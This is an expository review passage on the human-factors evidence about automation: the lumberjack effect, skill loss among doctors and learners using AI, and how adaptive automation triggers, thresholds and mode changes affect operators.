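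In each scenario the crew began by testing the valves that relieve excess pressure, and one of them stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing a block valve, a second valve on the same line. A disturbance such as a steam leak followed, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events activated the pressure relief system again, so a crew that hadn't closed the block valve risked losing coolant and letting the temperature fall too fast.

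Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness went up with more automation. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have had lower workload, been less aware of the situation and handled the failure worse.

In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning had also described their reanalysis of an earlier experiment with automated procedures. In that experiment, more automation made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, awareness or performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews, and didn't have to use the procedure software.

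Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague replied to the crew study in 2020. Their most important objection was that the procedure software never failed. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant. The software was there to help the crew manage such faults, so a crew with more help should, if anything, manage them better. Wickens and colleagues argued that the experimenters should have tested the lumberjack effect by making the software stop working or recommend a wrong step.

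The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show whether more automation had brought the benefit that is supposed to come with its drawbacks. If the automated procedures did not help the crews in normal work, the crews may have had little to lose when the automation failed.

The objection to the measure of situation awareness was that it tested the wrong knowledge. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight readings, such as pressures or temperatures, had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator may know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Because operators gave the ratings after the scenario, the ratings could also reflect what they had worked out after the critical moment. The crews may have understood the situation better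 with more automation, but this measure can't show how aware they were when the valve stuck.

The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported more difficulty working with it and felt less involved in what was happening. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, while Wickens and colleagues thought they bore directly on the question. The ratings are a reason for concern about how the crews would cope with a harder failure, but people can feel less involved and still act correctly.

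Finally, Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all the criticisms and still concluded that the lumberjack effect lacked support in complex work. They had added data from two more scenarios, which made the analysis considerably more sensitive, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the objection about numbers, but the objection about what failed remains, because more data on plant faults can't show how crews would respond to a software failure.

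### What counts as a failure of automation

In 2024 the dispute turned to this last point. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They proposed to sort failures by how they come about:

- **Elementary failures** are isolated faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
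- **Systemic failures** occur when automation does what its designers intended but receives false information, meets conditions they did not plan for, or conflicts with another automatic system.
- **Breakdowns in interaction** occur when the automation's design misleads the operator, for example by letting it switch to a mode that the operator can't see.

A narrow definition leaves out important cases, such as the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam. As the aircraft was coming in to land, a faulty altimeter indicated that it was already at ground level, so the automatic throttle reduced engine power, as it should at touchdown. The throttle was not broken, but the crew could no longer rely on it to keep the aircraft at a safe speed, and they noticed too late.

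The stuck valve in the nuclear simulator was a milder case. The valve had not closed, so the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met and the software could not continue. On the narrow definition, the plant had failed and the software was still working, but from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped helping them.

The wider definition makes the experiment more relevant to real control rooms but doesn't fully answer Wickens and colleagues. When software stops because of a stuck valve, the crew can see the problem and still has a correct account of the steps so far. If the software instead recommends the wrong step, they may have no sign that anything is wrong. An operator might handle the stoppage well but miss the wrong recommendation, so results for one kind of failure may not hold for another.

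The return-to-manual average in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. The meta-analysis cites Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots as an example of better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed, but includes it only in the average for routine performance. The best evidence that professionals in a realistic simulator are subject to the trade-off is therefore missing from both the return-to-manual average and Jamieson and Skraaning's table of studies of complex work.

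Other researchers wanted to extend or rearrange the categories. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposed looking at how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, instead of how a single operator does. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary classification based on an established account of human skills, rules and knowledge. A wider view can explain more accidents, but if every bad outcome involving a machine counts as an automation failure, the claim that automation makes failures worse becomes very hard to test.

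Experiments have covered only part of this range. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures in studies of automated driving and found only two studies with systemic failures. Experimenters also tend to include several failures in one session. The nuclear crews, for example, met a stuck valve in all four scenarios. People often miss the first failure, then get better at detecting later ones because they have learned to expect them. Somebody who supervises a system that fails once in several years gets no such warning, so experiments with repeated failures may underestimate the cost.

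### When more automation is worth its cost

Even when a trade-off is established, a designer choosing a system still needs to know the size of the benefit, the size of the cost and how often the automation fails. A large loss that almost never happens may be more acceptable than a small one that happens every day.

Suppose that a company can buy either of two systems for planning deliveries, which fail equally often. The more automated one saves an extra 2 minutes on every job when it works. When it fails, the staff need an extra 198 minutes to sort out the problem, because they have been less involved in the planning. Call the extra benefit ΔR, the extra loss ΔF and the probability of a failure on any one job p. The average advantage of the more automated system per job is

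(1 − p) × ΔR − p × ΔF

because it brings the benefit on the jobs where it works and the loss on the jobs where it fails. This is greater than zero when ΔR is greater than p × (ΔR + ΔF), which means that p has to be lower than

p* = ΔR / (ΔR + ΔF)

Here p* is 2/(2 + 198), or 1 per cent. If the system fails on one job in a hundred, the company saves 198 minutes on the 99 successful jobs, at 2 minutes each, and loses 198 minutes on the other. If it fails less often than that, the company saves time overall.

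ΔF is the difference in damage from a failure between the two systems, not the total damage. If the staff would need 300 minutes to recover with the less automated system and 498 with the more automated one, ΔF is still 198. The formula also assumes that the company can express the benefit and the loss in the same unit. This is easy when both are measured in minutes, but an airline would have to compare fuel or crew workload with lives. The formula also uses only averages, and a hospital might reasonably refuse a system that saves time on average if its rare failures could kill someone.

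Designers can't get ΔR or ΔF from the correlations in the meta-analysis, because the correlations don't show how large either change is. They have to measure both for their own system, which means measuring performance before and after a failure. A trial without a failure gives them only ΔR.

The company would also find it hard to be sure that failures are rare enough. A system that failed on 1 per cent of jobs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure (0.99^300 is about 0.05). The company therefore needs around 300 jobs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the extra loss were so large that p* was one in a million, the company would need around three million.

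ΔF may also depend on p. People who rarely see a failure have less reason to watch for one and less practice in dealing with it. Suppose that engineers improve the planning system until it fails on only 0.5 per cent of jobs, but the staff become so unused to failures that ΔF rises from 198 to 500 minutes. Then p* falls to 2/502, or about 0.4 per cent, and the company would do slightly better with the less automated system, even though the more automated one fails half as often as before. These numbers are invented, and greater reliability will often be worth having. But a designer can't measure ΔF once and assume that it will stay the same as the automation improves. One aim of adaptive automation is to reduce ΔF by keeping operators involved.

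### Skill after months with AI

The laboratory experiments reveal little about how skills fade, because students who have just learned a task have no long-established skill to lose. Studies of doctors who use AI are more informative. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, growths some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. This is a fairly low degree of automation, since the doctor still moves the camera, judges each growth and decides whether to remove it.

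In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

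A decline of a fifth within three months would be alarming, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

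A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

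| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their combined polyp detection rate without it was higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the beginning performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the combined rate. The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. Three of them found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning, and three found more.

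Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the two studies' results might differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and working without it for others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Habits such as waiting for the software to mark a polyp might affect unaided work while doctors are still using AI for other patients, then wear off once they stop. An earlier study had found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when they use the software, which would fit this explanation. If so, AI changed how the Polish doctors searched, but they could still search well.

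The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A decline as large as the central Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but the odds could have fallen by 10 or 20 per cent. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, and its less experienced doctors were still learning, so two years of practice could have offset some harm from AI. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to measure one person's skill.

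### Learning a skill with AI

Randomised trials are easier to run with people learning something new. They can show whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. This is a different question from whether experts lose one, but it matters for the next generation of operators. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of these trials.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn to use an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Those with access to AI did not finish the work significantly faster than those without it, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards. The difference in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which means that roughly 77 per cent of the engineers who worked without AI would score above the average of those who had it.

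Screen recordings suggested that the loss in learning depended on how the engineers used the AI. Those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn more than those who delegated it. But the researchers randomized only access to the AI, and the engineers chose how to use it. Those who delegated may have been less interested in the library, or found it harder, from the start.

Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, found the pattern predicted by the lumberjack effect. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations when they had to continue alone. The harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. This resembles the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed, since a hint helps someone analyse a problem, while a solution also makes the choice for them. However, as in the coding trial,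 people chose which kind of help to ask for, so the kind of help may not have caused the difference.

AI can sometimes improve learning. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a supervised test without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

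In a trial with 117 people, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that those who had help from ChatGPT wrote better essays, but found no difference in how much knowledge they gained compared with the others. Someone who judged their learning by the essays would have overestimated it. The same problem appeared in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. They consistently performed better with AI than they later did alone. In the final period, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

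The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing their own practice generally improved more slowly, but this relation did not appear among users who were also on the rosters of two major programming competitions. Qualifying for these competitions requires programming well without AI, which may select for people who use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. An employer who saw only the AI-assisted programs could not tell the two groups apart.

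## How adaptive automation decides to take over or hand back work

Designers use adaptive automation to give operators the help of a high degree of automation when they are overloaded, and the awareness and practice that come with a low degree the rest of the time. This only works if the system changes the division of work at suitable moments. Feigh and colleagues describe the process as a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

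1. Sensors and data feeds collect information about the operator, the machine, the task and the surroundings.
2. Software turns this information into an estimate, such as "the operator's workload is high".
3. A rule compares the estimate with a trigger.
4. If the trigger condition holds, the system changes something.
5. The system keeps sensing, and changes back when another condition holds.

For example, a system called the Communications Scheduler estimates how busy a soldier is. When workload is high, it takes over sorting incoming messages, changes their order, and holds them until the soldier asks for them. When workload falls, it can return to delivering messages as they arrive.

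Researchers have paid much more attention to starting an adaptation than to ending one. Feigh and colleagues point out that this is a serious gap, because aircraft have crashed after an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly. Handing work back can also add to operators' workload just when something has gone wrong. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a General Electric reactor whose control system can run normal operations automatically but switches to manual if it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. This avoids relying on the software in conditions that may not suit it, but gives the operators more to do.

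### What changes and what triggers the change

Feigh and colleagues sort adaptations into four kinds.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Who does a task | A collision-avoidance system takes over the flying when another aircraft is too close for the pilot to react in time |
| When a task happens | An airliner holds back minor warnings during take-off and landing |
| How the person and the system interact | The Communications Scheduler waits for a soldier's request instead of delivering each message |
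| What the system shows | A crowded display drops everything except the information that matters for the current task |

They also sort triggers into five kinds, and many systems combine several of them.

| Source of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | The operator's estimated workload is high, or the operator asks for help |
| System | A warship's software has difficulty identifying a target |
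| Environment | An aircraft detects anti-aircraft radar |
| Task or mission | The crew completes one phase of a mission |
| Time or place | An aircraft comes within 10 miles of the point where it will start its descent |

Events in the environment or the mission are fairly easy to detect, but they are only indirect evidence that the operator needs help. An experienced crew may handle an engine warning easily, and a tired one may struggle on an ordinary approach.

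A system can instead measure how well the operator is doing and step in when performance drops. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, repeats the psychologist Mark Scerbo's objection that such a system is entirely reactive, because the operator has to do badly before it helps. The system may also have little to measure. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* notes that people who work with highly automated systems often do very little that a computer could score.

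Adaptive automation can detect high workload before the main task suffers by giving the operator a second, less important task and watching for a decline in performance on it. In an experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2005), students cleared simulated aircraft for landing and monitored a gauge when they had attention to spare. The automation turned on when they did badly at the gauge task and off when they did well. However, the second task adds to the operator's workload.

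Physiological measurements avoid both problems in principle, because sensors can take them continuously without interrupting the work. Researchers are also trying to estimate situation awareness this way. The usual method is to pause the task and question the operator, which is impossible in a real emergency, so *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) looks for signals that could replace the questions.

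### An engagement index from brain waves

The best-known physiological trigger comes from NASA. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the recording into bands by frequency and calculates the power (strength) of each. The engagement index is

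beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Researchers associate beta waves, the fastest of the three, with attention and mental activity, and the slower alpha and theta waves with rest and lower alertness. If beta power is 12 and alpha and theta power are 10 and 14, in the same units, the index is 12/(10 + 14), or 0.5. If beta rises to 15 while alpha and theta fall to 8 and 12, the index rises to 0.75.

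To choose among several candidate indices, Pope and colleagues used each one to switch a task between manual and automatic control, and observed the pattern of switching. Under negative feedback, the person got the task back when the index fell and lost it when the index rose. If the index reflects engagement, doing the task should raise a low index, and the loop should keep engagement within a narrow range. Under positive feedback, the person got the task when the index was rising, which should raise it further and make the loop unstable. The formula above produced the expected difference between the two arrangements most clearly.

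This test was clever because nobody had to rate their own engagement. However, it shows only that the index responds to whether a person is doing the task or watching it, not that a person with a high index is paying attention to the right things.

The original experiment had six participants. In *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, Freeman (1995) repeated it with 36 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. Four electrodes towards the top and back of the head supplied the signals. The software first calculated the index over 40 seconds, then updated it every two seconds and checked whether it was rising or falling. Participants alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback.

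With the formula that Pope and colleagues preferred, the task again switched between manual and automatic control more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Average tracking error was also about 8 per cent lower under negative feedback (11.07, compared with 12.03). But technical problems left performance data for only 18 participants, and only for the periods when they had manual control. The improvement also didn't depend significantly on which of three indices controlled the switching, so it is weak evidence for this particular formula. The experiment didn't compare either adaptive arrangement with a fixed division of work.

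Freeman's rule used only whether the index was rising or falling and ignored its level. Someone whose index fell from 0.9 to 0.8 would get the task, and someone whose index rose from 0.4 to 0.5 would lose it, although the second person was less engaged. Freeman suggested that this might explain some odd results, such as beta power rising more than expected while the task was automatic under negative feedback. He recommended testing rules that use the level instead.

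### Errors in estimating the operator's state

Even a precise reading can be hard to interpret. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* notes that researchers have used the same index to measure attention, engagement and workload. These can call for opposite responses, since an overloaded pilot needs help and one who is concentrating well may not. In one study of real flights, the index was higher in difficult conditions, but the pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect. A system designed to treat a high index as a sign of good attention would have left them without help.

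The index also depends on how researchers define the frequency bands. Freeman counted activity from 8 to 13 cycles per second as alpha and from 13 to 22 as beta. *AttentivU*, a later paper on a device for improving students' engagement, defines alpha as 7 to 11 and beta as 11 to 20. Activity at 12 cycles per second therefore lowers the index under Freeman's definition but raises it under the later one, so a threshold from one study may be meaningless in another.

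Speaking, moving and strong emotion can affect physiological signals. People also differ, so engineers have had to retune EEG systems for each individual. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, warns that models trained on neurotypical operators may misread others.

Because overload is usually rare, even a fairly accurate workload estimate is an unreliable trigger. Suppose a system checks an operator's workload 1,000 times and the operator is overloaded at 50 of those checks. The estimate is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded. The system will detect 45 of the 50 overloads, but it will also signal an overload at 95 of the other 950 checks. Only 45 of its 140 signals, about a third, will be correct. A less sensitive system would give fewer false signals but miss more real overloads.

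O'Hara and Higgins found some support for combining triggers, for example by requiring both high estimated workload and a drop in performance. This prevents some false alarms, but waiting for performance to drop loses the main advantage of physiological measurement.

### Thresholds and repeated switching

The system also needs a threshold, the value at which the estimate triggers a change. Suppose an air traffic controller's estimated workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 65, 72, 68, 71, 66 and 38 at six successive checks. The automation is off at the start. The table shows what it does under three rules.

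| Rule | 65 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 66 | 38 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at 70 or above, off below 70 | off | on | off | on | off | off | 4 |
| On at 70 or above, off at 40 or below | off | on | on | on | on | off | 2 |
| On after two readings in a row of 70 or above, off at 40 or below | off | off | off | off | off | off | 0 |

With a single threshold, the task switches between the operator and the automation four times, although the workload hardly changes until the last check. If the checks are ten seconds apart, all four switches happen within half a minute. O'Hara and Higgins warn that this would distract operators, and compare it to an alarm that keeps starting and stopping because a reading hovers around the alarm limit.

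Using separate thresholds for engaging and releasing the automation, which engineers call hysteresis, reduces the number of switches to two, but it also makes the system's state depend on its history. At a reading of 65 the automation is off, but at 66, three checks after it engaged, it is on. This is one way adaptation becomes opaque, because a controller who knows the current reading and both thresholds still can't work out who has the task.

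The third rule triggers a change only if high workload lasts, as Taylor and colleagues (2013) proposed. This prevents a brief peak from causing a change, but here the controller never gets any help, despite being near or above the threshold most of the time.

The automation also affects the readings that control it. Suppose taking over the task lowers the controller's workload by 25 points. With a single threshold of 70, a reading of 72 turns the automation on, the reading drops to 47, the automation turns off, and the reading returns to 72. The task would keep switching between the controller and the automation even if the traffic stayed the same.

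With thresholds of 70 and 40, the automation stays on when the workload reading drops from 72 to 47. The controller gets the task back when the reading reaches 40, at which point the workload without automation would be 65. But if the automation lowered workload by 35 points instead of 25, the reading would drop from 72 to 37 and the repeated switching would start again. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the drop in workload that the automation causes. But if it is much larger, the automation keeps the task long after the controller could have managed it, which reduces the practice that adaptation is supposed to preserve.

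People also show a kind of hysteresis. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) explains that a period of high demand can keep affecting performance after the demand has fallen. An operator whose workload has just dropped may therefore be less ready to take a task back than one who has had little to do for a while, even if their workload readings are the same.

O'Hara and Higgins found almost no research on how designers should set thresholds, and none that established how long a system should wait before changing again.

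### What adaptation achieves

In Kaber and Endsley (2004), *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, students tracked and eliminated targets on a screen while doing a monitoring task. The experiment compared manual control, full automation, and control that alternated between person and computer at low, intermediate and high levels of automation. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the level of automation mainly determined how well the students did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. Low levels produced the best performance and intermediate levels the best awareness. Alternating control mainly affected workload and the monitoring task.

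The alternation followed a fixed schedule, so the computer could have taken over when a student was coping easily and handed the task back when the student was struggling. O'Hara and Higgins therefore don't count this as adaptive automation. The experiment gives evidence about the effects of alternating control, but it didn't test whether choosing the right moment to switch helps.

Switching control on a simple timer can restore an operator's attention for a while, without any estimate of the operator's state. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) summarises a US Navy programme in which people did several simulated flight tasks at once. In one experiment, a computer did one of the tasks for 40 minutes, the person did it for 10, and the computer then did it for another 40. People became worse at noticing the computer's failures during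 the first 40 minutes. After the manual period they were about as good as at the beginning, and then declined again at about the same rate. This result fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control a plant by hand for part of each shift.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found a similar effect in 1996. People's monitoring improved by about 66 per cent after a period of doing the monitoring task by hand. O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures.

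Jessica Johnson's meta-analysis *Teaming With Technology* (2025) combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. The results are in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of people with adaptive automation who would do better than the average person without it, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval | Share above the other group's average |
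|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload (lower is better) | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | about 0.40 | wider, no figures given | 66% |

This combination of benefits is encouraging because fixed automation tends to improve routine performance at the expense of awareness and recovery. But Johnson probably rounded the figures, since all three intervals are exactly 0.5 wide. Johnson also doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results differed, so readers can't check the averages or judge how well they apply to a particular system.

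A more basic problem is that Johnson combined studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. In the second kind, people may have done better simply because they had automation. Wilson and Russell (2007), for example, found that people who supervised four drones did 50 per cent better than with no help when a system responded to their physiological state by slowing down the targets and making messages easier to reach. Slower targets might have helped just as much at any other time. Johnson also included systems in which the user started the change, so the averages don't isolate the effect of automatic triggers.

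The safety figure combines detecting critical events, recovering from failures and situation awareness, so it doesn't measure how well people perform when they return to manual control. Only two of the studies tested people doing the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested that adaptive automation had slightly weakened people's manual skill. Higher trust isn't always an improvement, since people can trust a system more than it deserves.

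Johnson concludes that triggers based on the operator's state worked best, followed by those based on events and then those based on performance. The paper gives no effect sizes for these groups and treats many such influences only descriptively. The studies also differed in their tasks and types of help, so the kind of trigger may not explain the difference.

Some individual experiments made fairer comparisons. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) had students supervise unmanned vehicles with no automation, with target-identification software that was always on, or with similar software that turned on only when the student's performance fell below a set level. Students noticed more changes on a map and felt less burdened with the adaptive version than with the constant one, but their situation awareness was about the same.

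Another experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe tested whether the timing of help matters. One group got help with a tracking task when their EEG indicated high workload. Each person in a second group got help on the same schedule as someone in the first, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and reported lower workload. Both groups had the same amount of help and the same number of changes, so the difference probably came from matching the help to each person's workload.

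Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), adaptive automation helped people detect threats in some conditions but did not significantly change their workload. Most participants in the studies O'Hara and Higgins reviewed were students with little training, using simplified simulations on desktop computers. Professional crews who know their equipment well might need less help, or might find unexpected changes more disruptive.

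### New costs in triggers, handoffs and testing

Adaptive automation reduces some of the problems of a fixed division of work but creates others. The triggers need sensors, tuning and maintenance, and they create a record of the operator's mental state. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that an organisation could collect this data to support operators, then start using it to decide who gets promoted or who is fit for duty. Operators in a hierarchical organisation may find it hard to refuse.

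Every handoff also adds work, because the operator has to notice the change, find out what state the task is in and adjust to a new role. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that these changes harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when a workload trigger would cause a handoff.

Dividing a single task can be harder than handing over all of it. In one of the Navy experiments, people watched a panel of dials and responded to abnormal readings. Their workload went up when the automation took over only some of the responses. Participants still had to spot each abnormal reading, and then also work out whether they were supposed to respond to it.

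Operators may also need time to get used to adaptive help. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled robots with both hands. On the first task, their mental workload ratings averaged 4.3 without assistance, 5.9 with assistance, and 6.2 with assistance that adapted to their emotional state. The paper attributes the increase to learning how the robot would intervene. People with the adaptive version did report fewer negative feelings on this task than those with the other kind of assistance.

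A designer can include the burden of handoffs in the rule for switching. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) does this in a mathematical model of when a person should take over from a robot. The model recommends a takeover only when the probability that the person is inclined to intervene is above a threshold. In the simplest case, the threshold is 50 per cent if switching is equally burdensome in both directions. It rises as taking over becomes more burdensome for the person. To use such a rule, designers have to measure the burden of a handoff, which will vary with the person and the situation.

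Adaptive automation is also much harder to test than a fixed design, which has one division of work and no planned handoffs. If either a person or a computer can do each of three tasks, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible divisions of work. In each division, any one of the three tasks could change hands, which makes 24 possible handoffs. With five tasks, there are 32 divisions and 160 handoffs.

Designers can rule out many of these combinations, but they need to test the rest, including what happens when the automation fails. The extra loss from a failure may differ with the division of work and may be greatest just after a handoff, when the operator is still working out what has changed. A few trials of the system in its usual state would not reveal this.

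## How adaptation becomes hard for the operator to follow

Some smartphones silence themselves when the owner's calendar shows an appointment, an adaptation that Feigh and colleagues use as an example. Suppose someone's meeting is cancelled but stays in the calendar, and they miss a call. They may not have noticed that the phone was silent. If they did notice, they may not know why, and may suspect a broken speaker. Even if they know why, they may not be able to predict whether the phone will also go silent for tomorrow's lunch, which is marked as tentative.

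Adaptation is opaque when the operator doesn't notice a change, doesn't know why it happened, or can't predict the next one. These three failures of understanding can occur separately. A light that comes on when the automation takes over a task lets the operator notice the change but doesn't explain it. An operator who learns the reason afterwards may still not see the next change coming. Another may predict the changes well without knowing what triggers them, because the automation always takes over at the same point in a flight.

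*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, divides pilots' problems with automation in a similar way. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves. According to the paper, operators may misidentify the current mode, not understand how it behaves, or have trouble predicting what will happen. The paper notes that such problems were present in four recent accidents involving highly automated airliners.

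### Hidden triggers and estimates

An adaptive system is hard to follow if the operator can't see what it responds to. The operator knows something about the current tasks and the state of the machine, but can't see the software's estimate of their workload. Operators can feel how busy they are, but that feeling may not match an estimate based on their brain waves.

Operators can understand a change in automation even when they can't see it happen. Inagaki describes how an airliner delays the fire bell if an engine catches fire during take-off, so that the noise doesn't distract the pilots at a critical moment. The bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time has passed, so silence doesn't prove that there is no fire. But pilots can learn this rule in training, and they can check the height and time for themselves. If the bell instead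 stayed silent whenever software estimated that they were too busy, they could not check that estimate in the same way.

Displays can also hide a change by continuing to look normal. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after losing its satellite positioning signal. The navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course even as the ship drifted many miles away. The crew disregarded lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. The chart combined the navigation data into one simple picture, which was convenient when the data were good but did not show how reliable the position was.

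### Measuring the uncertainty

Information theory offers a way to measure how unpredictable a hidden trigger makes a system. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose an adaptive system has control of a task in 20 per cent of minutes, depending on a workload estimate that the operator can't see. If the operator has no other clue, the uncertainty about who will have the task in a given minute is

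−(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits

The uncertainty is less than that of a coin toss because the operator can always guess that the automation doesn't have the task and be right four times out of five. Other knowledge reduces the uncertainty further. The table is for an assumed case in which traffic is heavy half the time, and the automation has the task in 35 per cent of the heavy minutes and 5 per cent of the light ones. In this case, the automation also has a one-in-five chance each minute of giving the task back, so it keeps the task for five minutes on average.

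| What the operator knows | Average uncertainty per minute |
|---|---|
| Only that the automation has the task in 20% of minutes | 0.72 bits |
| Whether traffic is heavy | 0.61 bits |
| Who had the task a minute ago | 0.37 bits |
| The current workload estimate and the rule | 0 bits |

Knowing how heavy the traffic is helps the operator only a little, because the automation responds to the estimate, not the traffic itself. Knowing who had the task a minute ago halves the uncertainty, but only for an operator who noticed the last change. An operator who misses one change therefore finds the next one harder to predict.

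Displaying the estimate and the rule could remove the operator's uncertainty about the current minute, provided the rule uses no other inputs. The operator would still have to predict how the estimate will change over the next few minutes. Reading the display would also add work, including during busy periods, when the automation is supposed to help. If checking it takes two seconds every minute, the operator spends two minutes of each hour on it.

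Bits measure how unpredictable the changes are, not how much they matter. A system that unpredictably dims a screen could have the same score as one that unpredictably stops controlling an aircraft's speed. The calculation also leaves out the operator's need to know why the automation changed. Johnson mentions a study in which automation changed modes too often, or for no clear reason. Users could see each change but couldn't tell whether the automation was adapting deliberately or was broken.

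### Modes and automation surprises

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes a mode error as an operator doing something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The chapter argues that this takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode, so the error is neither purely human nor purely a machine failure.

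The best-known research on this concerns the flight management system, a computer that can guide an aircraft along a route the pilots have programmed. In a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their studies of how airline pilots work with this system. They first collected pilots' accounts of problems and observed pilots learning to use it. They then designed a simulated flight around the situations that had caused trouble, to test what pilots understood about the system and whether they could keep track of its behaviour.

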